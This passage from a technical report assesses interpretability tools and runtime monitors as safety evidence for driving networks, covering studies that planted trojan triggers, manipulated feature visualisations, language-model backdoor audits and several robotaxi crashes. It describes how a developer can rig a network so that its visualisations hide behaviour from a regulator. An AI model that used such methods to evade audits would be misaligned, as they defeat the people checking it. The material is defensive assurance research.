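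People using any single method chose correctly no more than half the time on average, and no method worked for the style triggers. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. If some people recognised the trigger and the rest guessed, a score of 50% means that about 43% recognised it. An audit with that detection rate would miss 57% of flaws. By the earlier formula for the value of evidence, a clean result would be worth at most about 51 million failure-free miles, even if the audit never raised a false alarm and every bad car had a flaw of this type.

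Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association. The people in the study could also choose from a list that contained the right answer, which an analyst examining a pedestrian detector does not have.

The team also found that pictures of what individual neurons respond to helped less than pictures made to maximise the wrong answer. Three of the four best methods came from research on attacking networks, and their success is measured by the network's output. An assessor might therefore learn more by trying hard to make the detector fail than by examining its individual neurons.

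### Later tests on language models

Neither experiment included sparse autoencoders, which became popular later, so the detection rates are for an earlier generation of tools. Much of the newer evidence comes from language models. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work in which researchers used a language model's activations to detect a deliberately planted behaviour that standard tests did not reveal. A safety case would need this kind of success, but the researchers knew what they were looking for.

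The survey also cites a 2026 finding that AI agents auditing other models gained no clear benefit from current mechanistic tools over asking the models questions and studying their answers. Barez and colleagues list behavioural tests, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and automated auditing as the promising methods for auditing a model before release. They list sparse autoencoders for monitoring a model in use, but not for auditing.

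### Pictures that can mislead

Several of the methods Casper's team tested rely on feature visualisation, in which a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. If the result looks like feathers, an analyst concludes that the neuron detects feathers.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can make feature visualisations display anything. They added a small group of units to an image classifier, including one trained to tell photographs from synthetic pictures. In the altered network, a neuron that responded to feathers still does so when the input is a photograph. It responds to something else when the input is the visualisation program's synthetic pattern, so the finished picture might show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to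 68.7%. With a second technique, the team made all 512 neurons in a layer of another network produce nearly identical pictures without changing that network's accuracy.

The team describes a scenario in which a company wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, but doesn't know whether the scenario could become realistic. Generated pictures can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the network. The team generated a picture for each class in an unaltered network and compared the activations it caused with those caused by real photographs of the class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated "cat" picture were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The network was processing the generated pictures differently from the photographs, so they were poor evidence of how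 it recognises a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the technique can remove the problem entirely. A feature visualisation shows an input that produces a neuron's strongest response, and many different neurons can respond most strongly to the same input. Suppose two neurons give their strongest response, 1.0, to the same ideal picture of a pedestrian. For a person in a rain cape, one might give 0.9 and the other zero. Their visualisations would be identical, so nobody could use them to predict which neuron would miss the person. The proof covers neural networks in general, and visualisations are guaranteed to predict a neuron's responses only for extremely simple functions.

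Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. SemanticLens uses real photographs instead, but according to the same paper, a developer can manipulate the choice of photographs too.

### Larger networks are no easier to read

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret, as they might be because they have more neurons and could give each one a single job. It compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

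Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons. When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for each of the nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest, and synthetic pictures helped them less than photographs did for every network.

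The 80% applies only to the easiest version of the task, where the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in the whole collection. With slightly less extreme photographs, tested for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the extreme cases but not to predict the neuron's usual behaviour. Labelling a neuron from its top few images may therefore mislead, because the responses that determine whether a detector finds a half-hidden pedestrian are probably much weaker than the responses to those images.

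Zimmermann and colleagues studied single neurons. Features found by a sparse autoencoder may be easier to understand, and the same experiment would work for them. The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take over 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000, which is modest for vehicle approval.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also vary with its seed, the random starting point of its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that a set of features found this way is one useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a list of the features the network "truly"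 uses.

If the same happened with a pedestrian detector, two assessors could analyze the same network and report mostly different features. This matters less if the features they share are the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, in a dictionary an eighth the size of Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

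The team then found that removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the activation space in every run, which suggests that each autoencoder divided that region differently. An analyst could therefore train a dozen autoencoders, keep the features that recur, and have some confidence that another team would find them too.

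Keeping only recurring features works least well for rare features, which can be critical to safety. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns in the text, but nobody has shown that the same is true of vision. A detector's feature for people in rain capes would also be rare, so an analyst who kept only recurring features might discard it. Such a feature could have a small average effect and still matter a great deal in a few dangerous scenes.

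### No natural size for a dictionary

The analyst also has to choose how many features the dictionary should contain. If there were one correct list of features, a large enough dictionary should recover it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on two language models, with dictionaries of up to about 98,000 features.

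In the first test, features from larger dictionaries were moved into smaller ones. Some duplicated what the smaller dictionary already contained, but others improved its reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The larger dictionaries were also flawed, because many of their features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

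This follows from how the autoencoders learn. Suppose each image contains one of three shapes in one of three colours. A small dictionary can describe the images with six features, using two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. Training rewards using few features at once, so it favours combined features such as "blue square" even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

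A pedestrian detector's dictionary could similarly contain "person", "person at night" and "person on a crossing". Ablating a feature labelled "crossing" might then leave much of the crossing information in place, because part of it belongs to "person on a crossing". Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. For a safety case, a developer should report the result for every size tried, because they could otherwise easily pick one that gives a reassuring answer.

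### Features that stay silent

A label such as "pedestrian" describes the inputs that activate a feature, but the feature may not respond to every pedestrian. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this kind of gap in a language model. They took texts that activated a feature, had another model write similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it.

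Of 1,347 features with clear meanings, all but 82 responded to more than half of the similar texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, almost the same share as for texts that did activate it. These figures describe a favourable selection, because the team had excluded about four-fifths of the original sample: rare features and those that failed on shortened examples. Larger dictionaries did worse on average.

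One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "maths" feature that does not activate because an "algebra" feature does. In a detector, a "child" feature could similarly keep the "person" feature from activating. A runtime monitor that tracked only the "person" feature would then miss children, even if the detector itself found them.

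These four studies all concern language models, but the instability also occurs in vision. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that small changes to the training images can produce a substantially different dictionary. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, features can point in any direction, including one that no image produces. Requiring each feature to be a weighted average of activations from real images, as the archetypal version does, made dictionaries more stable across four vision models. Older dictionary-learning methods were also more stable than ordinary sparse autoencoders, but they reconstructed the activations less well.

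### The precedent of neuron coverage

Even a perfectly stable measure can be a poor guide to faults. In 2017, DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks, introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above some threshold. The measure is modelled on the structural coverage of ordinary software, is simple to calculate, and gives the same result every time. Other researchers soon devised variants and built tools that generate images to increase coverage.

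The measure rests on the assumption that a set of tests with higher coverage will find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this assumption in 2020 and found that images generated to raise coverage revealed fewer faults, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

A likely reason is that coverage counts neurons one at a time, while a network's errors often depend on combinations of them. In the earlier example of a detector that fails only in rain at dusk, one photograph in rain and another at dusk could give complete coverage without revealing the failure. Sahu and Carlan's proposal to record which neurons are active together addresses this weakness, but it needs the same check against real faults before an assessor relies on it.

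### Five dimensions of evaluation

Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard for such checks. Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions and reporting all the results, including unfavourable ones. The table applies each dimension to the claim that a detector relies on a feature for zebra crossings.

| Dimension | Question | Check on the crossing feature |
|---|---|---|
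| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Compare the feature's estimated effect on pedestrian boxes with the effect of ablating it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Count the images in which ablation has a meaningful effect, and report the reconstruction error |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Train the autoencoder again with other seeds and settings, and look for the same feature |
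| Causal validity | Is the part necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablate and amplify the feature, do the same to random features, and check the effect on boxes around cars |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Test whether engineers who have read it can predict the detector's errors on new images better than others |

A method can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, a dictionary might reconstruct nearly all of the activity but change with every seed, or engineers might find a label helpful even though the feature has no effect on the output. The framework does not specify what scores are good enough. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold would need calibration, and that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies.

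The survey mainly warns about false confidence. In a hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a network's computation, finds nothing dangerous and calls the network safe, but the danger lies in the other 70%. In practice, nobody can measure this percentage reliably. A sparse autoencoder adds a further gap because it is a separate network that imitates the original's activations, so a mechanism missing from it may still exist in the original.

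Careful explanations can also turn out to be incomplete, even for networks far simpler than any pedestrian detector. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that researchers trained on a type of algebra problem. One team explained in 2023 how the networks solved it. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both had left something out.

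The survey recommends that analysts state exactly what they examined. An assessor can weigh the claim "We found no reliance on crossings among the 400 features with the largest effects", but "The detector does not rely on crossings" goes beyond the evidence.

### Testing one finding at a time

Defenders of mechanistic analysis can reply that a safety case usually needs particular findings about the network rather than a complete account of it. An analyst can test such a finding even if most of the dictionary is unstable or unexplained.

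Suppose an analyst claims that a detector depends on crossings to detect pedestrians at dusk. The analyst takes 100 new photographs of people on crossings at dusk and uses the feature's activity to predict, in writing, the 40 in which the detector will lose the pedestrian if the crossing is erased. An engineer then erases the crossing from all 100. If the detector loses the pedestrian in 36 of those 40 and in only 3 of the other 60, the claim has passed a demanding test. A different random seed might have divided the features differently, but the prediction would still have been right.

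Ablation can provide a second test, as long as the analyst also ablates random features of similar strength. If the detector misses 30 more pedestrians when the crossing feature is removed, but only 2 more on average when random features are removed, the effect is probably specific to the crossing feature. If it misses 25 more when random features are removed, the detector is sensitive to disturbance in general. Together, the two tests address most of the objections in this section, since neither relies on a persuasive picture or assumes that the dictionary is complete.

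This is a good defence of positive findings, and it probably describes the best use of current methods, but it doesn't support claims that something is absent. A successful prediction about crossings is no evidence that the detector lacks other shortcuts, and a search that finds none is weak evidence unless we know how often the method detects shortcuts that exist.

### What qualification would require

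Standards for conventional software already deal with tools that might be wrong. DO-178C, the aviation guidance, calls for qualification when a tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. ISO 26262, the automotive standard, has developers consider whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice.

By this logic, an interpretability tool that only suggests new tests needs little or no qualification. The requirements change if a developer wants to skip tests because the tool found no shortcut, because a shortcut the tool missed could then end up in the product.

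Qualifying such a tool would be harder than qualifying a coverage analyser, which has a clear specification because a test either ran a line of code or did not. A sparse autoencoder could run exactly as its programmers intended and still miss the shortcut. Qualification would therefore have to rest on measured performance for a stated type of network, with settings fixed in advance. The settings matter because one choice about how to process the activations can greatly change the result, as Mikriukov and colleagues found using stability scores.

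A separate team should plant the flaws without telling the analysts what they are. To meet the standard calculated earlier, the analysts would have to find 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46. The flaws should also vary in strength. Casper's team used small pictures as triggers that worked more than 90% of the time, and ordinary objects that worked 31% to 43% of the time. A tool qualified only on the small pictures might miss subtler flaws.

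The trial also needs networks without shortcuts, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by reporting a shortcut in every network. A second group of analysts should repeat the work with new random seeds, to check that the result doesn't depend on one team or one dictionary. Since a developer can alter a network to deceive a known tool, the assessor should choose some of the methods and run them independently.

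Even then, the qualification would cover only the kinds of flaw included in the trial. The tools that Adebayo's and Casper's teams tested did best with compact, visible cues such as tags and small pictures, and worst with blur and style, which affect large parts of the image. Fog, glare and a dirty lens do the same on the road, so an assessor would want the trial to include flaws of that kind before accepting a clean result for a camera system.

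## Evidence from road trials, runtime monitors and crash investigations

Most interpretability methods examine a finished network, so their explanations can be wrong about how it works. Developers can instead build the explanation into the network and make its decisions depend on it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026) describes a joint project of MIT and the robotaxi company Motional that did this with the planner of a real car. The resulting network is called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net).

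### How CW-Net scores a path

The original planner receives a description of the surrounding objects from a separate perception system. It considers 146 candidate paths and turns each one, together with its surroundings, into a list of numbers z. A final layer then scores the path by how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The team replaced this final layer with two new parts:

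score = R(C(z)).

C is a classifier that turns z into a strength for each of eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R calculates the score from those strengths alone. The team left the rest of the planner unchanged. They trained C and R together so that C would match labels for each type of scenario and R would choose the same path as the original planner. In simulation, the driving results differed by less than 1%.

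Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because nothing can affect the score except through the concepts, a guarantee that heatmaps lack. However, this doesn't guarantee that each number measures the concept it is named after. On held-out data, when C reported a concept it was right only 23% of the time on average, and its score for recognising cyclists was close to zero. The planner still drove about as well as before using only these numbers, so they probably carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. An engineer who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" rise before the car brakes knows that this number was one of the few that determined the score, but not that it represents a stopped vehicle.

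CW-Net also explains only the planner. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from the planner's input, so the concepts can't reveal the mistake.

### Three surprises on a private track

The car drove itself with CW-Net only on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. The researchers set a rough plan for each day and waited for the car to do something unexpected.

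The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

The car also kept stopping just before a pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle", and the car moved off once the driver steered it away from some parked cars. For this case the team used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concepts ran alongside the original scoring layer without influencing it, so the claim of causal faithfulness doesn't apply to this version.

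The tests with a cyclist matter most for safety. The car stopped safely every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began turning on self-driving mode at lower speeds. The team later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system had braked each time.

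An assessor who watched only the car's behaviour would have passed this planner. But engineers could also have found the fault by checking which objects the planner accepts or which paths it chose, both of which ordinary logs can record. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the paper, describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". A planner close to release should not have a gap this basic.

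### What people could predict

The team then tested whether the explanations help people other than the safety drivers. Nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings from the track and chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour. They then saw the explanations and answered again. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved, either by choosing the right reason or by adjusting their confidence in the right direction. The study had no comparison group, and some people will choose an answer just because a display points to it.

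A larger online study had a comparison group. The team recruited 100 people and analysed the answers of 99, of whom 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw only speed and steering. After each clip, participants answered questions about what the car had registered, why it was acting as it did, and what it would do if something changed. Seeing the concepts improved predictions in surprising events by 0.606 standard deviations (95% interval 0.203 to 1.009). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would predict better than one who didn't about 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 56% to 76%.

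In ordinary events, the differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the estimate for understanding why the car acted as it did was −0.514, so the explanations may have confused people in these events.

The clips in this study came from public roads in Las Vegas, with a person driving. For safety reasons, CW-Net only ran in the background. The researchers chose moments when the human driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track, so the participants were judging a car the planner was not driving.

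The study also did not show that better predictions of a car's actions make it safer, because no participant had to take over from the car and the team did not measure crashes or near misses. To show lower risk, researchers would have to find out whether drivers with the display intervene sooner and whether reading it takes their eyes off the road. In a safety case for a supervised car, the study could support the claim that drivers can anticipate some of the car's failures. A driverless car has no driver to inform, so the benefit would have to come through engineers, as Kenny suggests in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

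### Monitors that read internal activity

A runtime monitor can also check the network while it operates. It must assess the current situation soon enough for the car to slow down or hand over control, whereas UL 4600's safety performance indicators track whether a claim still holds over many trips.

A novelty monitor learns what the network's activity normally looks like. Developers run the training images through the network and fit a probability distribution p to the activations h. For each new image, the monitor calculates

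novelty = −log p(h),

which is large when the activity is unusual. A failure monitor learns from labelled examples instead. Developers record the activations when the network succeeds and when it fails, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart.

Novelty monitors may help with unknown hazardous scenarios because nobody has to name the scenario or understand the network. If a flooded underpass produces unusual activity in the network, the monitor can raise an alarm even if no engineer anticipated it. The monitor won't catch a hazard that the network processes as something familiar, such as a person in a rain cape processed as empty street. Many unusual scenes are also harmless, so novelty alone is a poor guide to danger. Failure monitors are better at predicting the kinds of failure they were trained on, but they can't be trained on failures that nobody has seen.

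Some novelty monitors don't need access to the network. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes passing the camera image through a separate, general-purpose vision model and checking whether that model's features look unusual.

### A monitor for missed objects

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a failure monitor for a network that detects road users from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. For each of the network's channels, the monitor calculates five simple statistics, such as the average and maximum activity. A second, small network uses these statistics from four successive frames to estimate the probability that the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

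The monitor's AUC was 0.704, meaning that a frame with a miss got a higher score than a frame without one about 70% of the time. Using one frame instead of four lowered it to 0.686. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor had to raise false alarms on 75.9% of the rest. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so among 1,000 frames it would raise 145 correct alarms and about 640 false ones. With a stricter threshold, it would catch half of the frames with a miss, raising about 76 correct alarms and 200 false ones.

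Whether such a monitor reduces risk depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Suppose every correct alarm prevents the harm from a miss and every false alarm makes the car slow down needlessly. At the stricter threshold, the monitor is worth having only if a needless slowdown does less than about 0.38 times the harm of an unnoticed miss. Slowing gently on an empty road easily meets that condition, but braking hard in dense traffic may not. Yatbaz and colleagues offer the monitor as an additional low-overhead signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

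They also tested a monitor that uses only the detector's confidence. It did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and at least one usually gets a high confidence score. This shows that internal activity can be better for flagging misses than a crude summary of the output, but it doesn't show whether a careful summary would do as well.

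### Monitors that read only outputs

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) made the fairer comparison in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They studied LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, an end-to-end planner. For each network, they trained one monitor on internal activity and another on information available without looking inside the network. The table gives each monitor's AUC for predicting large errors.

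| Monitor | Lane mapping | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity only | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs, plus the car's motion and route command for the planner | 0.825 | 0.924 |

Adding internal activity to the output monitor gave no statistically clear improvement for either network. The planning result could be partly circular, because the researchers defined an error by how far the planned path strayed from the recorded one, and the output monitor takes the planned path as input. They repeated the test with errors that depend on information the output monitor doesn't receive, such as the distance to other road users, and again found no clear gain. A novelty monitor on LaneSegNet's internal activity scored at most 0.729, lower than the monitor trained on examples of errors.

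These results don't rule out that internal access might help detect missed pedestrians. A badly drawn lane leaves traces in the output, such as a kink or an implausible width, while a missed pedestrian may leave none. But an assessor should not accept an internal monitor's success as evidence that internal access was needed unless the developer has also tried a good output monitor.

Output monitors can work well when engineers know which failures to look for. *Taming Silent Failures*, a 2025 paper, reports that the FAME monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. In the two failures it missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that mistake. These samples are small, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high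 as 3.6%. That many false alarms would be a nuisance in a car that meets hundreds of normal scenarios a day.

### Failure alarms for robots

Robot arms can fail thousands of times in simulation without hurting anyone, so researchers have tested internal monitors more thoroughly on them. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They gave the features names such as "gripper closing next" and kept only the names that also fitted new attempts. Their monitor, MIND, raises an alarm when the named features behave differently than in successful attempts.

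In simulation, MIND caught 99% of one network's failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of its successful attempts. A monitor that read all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. Results were much weaker on a physical robot. On a task with a pot and a stove, the best monitor chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. When the robot stacked cups, the monitor caught every failure involving the second cup and none involving the first.

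MIND was much better at detecting failures than at explaining them. On another of the simulated networks, a language model used MIND's record to diagnose each failure, but named the right type in only 15 of 48 cases. A monitor can therefore be useful even when its explanations are unreliable.

An alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, restarted a simulated robot from many points in its failed attempts to find the moment after which it could hardly ever recover. With a low alarm threshold, 88% of failures triggered an alarm before that moment, but 64% of successful attempts also triggered one. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms to 14% of successful attempts, but it also reduced early enough alarms to 33% of failures.

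High detection rates can also come from the way researchers run the test. Successful attempts usually end as soon as the robot finishes the task, while failed ones continue until time runs out. A clock that raises an alarm when an attempt takes unusually long will therefore catch most failures from elapsed time alone. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran such a clock on the same tests as FIPER, a published robot monitor. When accuracy on failures and accuracy on successes were averaged, the clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, scoring 0.971 against 0.712 on one of them. FIPER did better on a measure that rewards early alarms. Ahmed and colleagues had checked for this problem and found that a rule based on time alone raised its alarms much later than MIND did.

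The next table lists the detection and false-alarm rates. The tests differ too much for a ranking, since a lidar frame is much harder to judge than a robot's complete attempt.

| Monitored system | What the monitor reads | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | Internal activity | 95% | 76% of frames without a miss |
| Lidar detector | Confidence of the output | 95% | 96% of frames without a miss |
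| Driving perception (FAME) | Outputs | 29 of 31 | None in 100 normal scenarios |
| Simulated robot (MIND) | Named internal features | 99% | 3% of successful attempts |
| Physical robot at a stove (MIND) | Internal features | 8 of 11 | One successful attempt |
| Simulated robot, low threshold | Internal features | 88%, while recovery was possible | 64% of successful attempts |
| Simulated robot, high threshold | Internal features | 33%, while recovery was possible | 14% of successful attempts |

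### Carrying a monitor into a safety case

None of these rates is yet a claim about vehicle safety. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, went a step further with a monitor based on fuzzy rules, which allow a situation to belong to a category to some degree. The monitor learns when an object detector tends to miss things, based on the weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality such as contrast, but it doesn't use the network's internal activity.

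The monitor sorted driving images into ten groups of conditions and marked two as unreliable, one of them a type of dark, low-contrast city street at night. The team excluded both from the operational design domain. It then built a safety case for one hazard, a stopped car ahead, and calculated the risk per camera frame as

0.23 × 0.0022 × 1 = 0.0005.

The first number is the detector's miss rate in the remaining conditions. The second is the chance of reaching a stopped car in any one frame, assuming one stopped car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames a second. The third is the chance that a miss causes a crash, set at 100% to be deliberately pessimistic.

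If every miss caused a crash, the result would mean a crash about every two kilometres, but the system the team describes can crash only after 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in 800 million, or one crash in roughly 400 million kilometres. If the detector tends to miss the same car in every frame, as in the stop-sign example, the true rate is much closer to one crash every two kilometres. The safety case therefore depends almost entirely on how misses cluster, which tests on separate images can't measure.

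The team also tested the monitor as a live alarm within the permitted conditions. It caught none of the hazardous misses (about 11, judging from the published rates) and needlessly interrupted the detector on 3.2% of images. Salvi and colleagues reply that little was left to gain once they had excluded the worst conditions. The rules are still useful for deciding where the detector should operate, and an assessor can read them without knowing anything about neural networks.

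### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Crash investigations show in detail what failed and what the developers could have known, but they cover too few cases to estimate how often a type of failure occurs.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

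Other parts of the system failed too. The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road, and criticised Uber's weak safety management.

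The ordinary logs contained the whole sequence of labels and showed when braking should have begun. The NTSB did not consider whether internal analysis could have revealed the problem beforehand, so any answer is an inference. Analyzing the classifier might have shown that it had no stable representation of a person pushing a bicycle. But a staged test with someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road would probably have shown the changing labels, and a simple output monitor could have flagged them. The deleted history and the one-second delay were design decisions in ordinary software, and a code review would have been the right way to examine them.

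### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The most detailed technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired. According to Exponent, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, and it was programmed to move the car out of traffic after one. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs, and the perception system detected them briefly but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

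Both perception and the collision-response logic therefore failed. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the response, and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the failure-free formula, ruling out even the higher rate, one crash every 10 million miles, would have taken 30 million miles of test driving without such a crash.

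Video and logs showed the dragging within hours. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. Better explanations of the network would not have fixed these problems with reporting.

Internal analysis could plausibly have helped with the perception failure, though this is again an inference. Engineers could have looked for features that respond to a person lying partly under the car and found that the network had none. But anyone who had thought of that situation could have tested it with a dummy. A novelty monitor seems more promising, because legs beside a wheel at very close range probably produce unusual activity, and an alarm could have kept the car stationary. A rule to stay still after any collision with a possible pedestrian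 would have had the same effect without a monitor.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around such a bus in Atlanta. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles.

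Which component failed is less clear than in the other two cases. Waymo said that the bus in Atlanta was partly blocking a driveway and that the lights and stop arm were not visible from its car's position. On that account, the sensors had a limited view and the car proceeded without the missing information. That would not explain every violation that bus cameras recorded in Austin. Because the robotaxis had not hit any children, these events do not appear in the crash statistics that make Waymo's record look so good.

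Waymo's logs would have contained each encounter, but somebody had to recognise it as a violation, and in Austin footage from the school district's cameras revealed many of them. Internal analysis might have shown beforehand that an extended stop arm had too little influence on the planned path. This is also an inference, and it assumes that the perception system had registered the arm. A tester could check the same thing by parking a bus on a closed road and extending the arm. Internal analysis might have been more useful after the first update, when Waymo needed to know whether the update had changed how the software responds to stopped buses in general or only in the situations that engineers had replayed.

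## Evidence and rules in aviation, medicine and construction

Waymo could release a software update, learn that its cars were still passing stopped school buses, and update the software again. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to satisfy an authority before its aircraft carry passengers, so aviation regulators have described in some detail what evidence they expect for a neural network.

### What EASA asks of developers

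The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper that sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes the decisions and acts on them. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely or not at all. The paper's second issue, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2.

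At both levels, developers must provide learning assurance. This means taking planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network works on data it has not seen. Learning assurance extends established aviation software assurance methods, such as those in DO-178C, to systems that learn from data.

EASA also requires explainability, for two audiences. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can understand in time to use, starting with systems that help them choose an action. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need more detail, whatever the system's level. Explanations for these experts should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the "absence of unintended behaviours". ISO/PAS 8800, the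 car industry's AI specification, has a similar aim, but EASA also tells developers to identify and document explanation methods for achieving it.

An analysis of the network's internals could meet this objective, but EASA does not require one. Developers may explain the whole network, its individual outputs, or both, so a heatmap might be enough. For the whole network, EASA suggests, as illustrative examples, pictures of what its filters respond to, generated images, and the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a developer can manipulate such pictures, so an authority that accepts them should also ask for tests of the claims they support. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and lets them address the remaining risk in other ways.

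The system must also monitor whether its inputs are within its operational design domain. The National Academies point out that if the system uses machine learning for this check, for example to recognise fog, it will sometimes fail to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for.

If a developer installs the network in a different aircraft or changes the development environment, EASA expects the explanation methods to be reviewed again, so an internal analysis would need updating along with the product. Running the same network on new hardware does not require this review.

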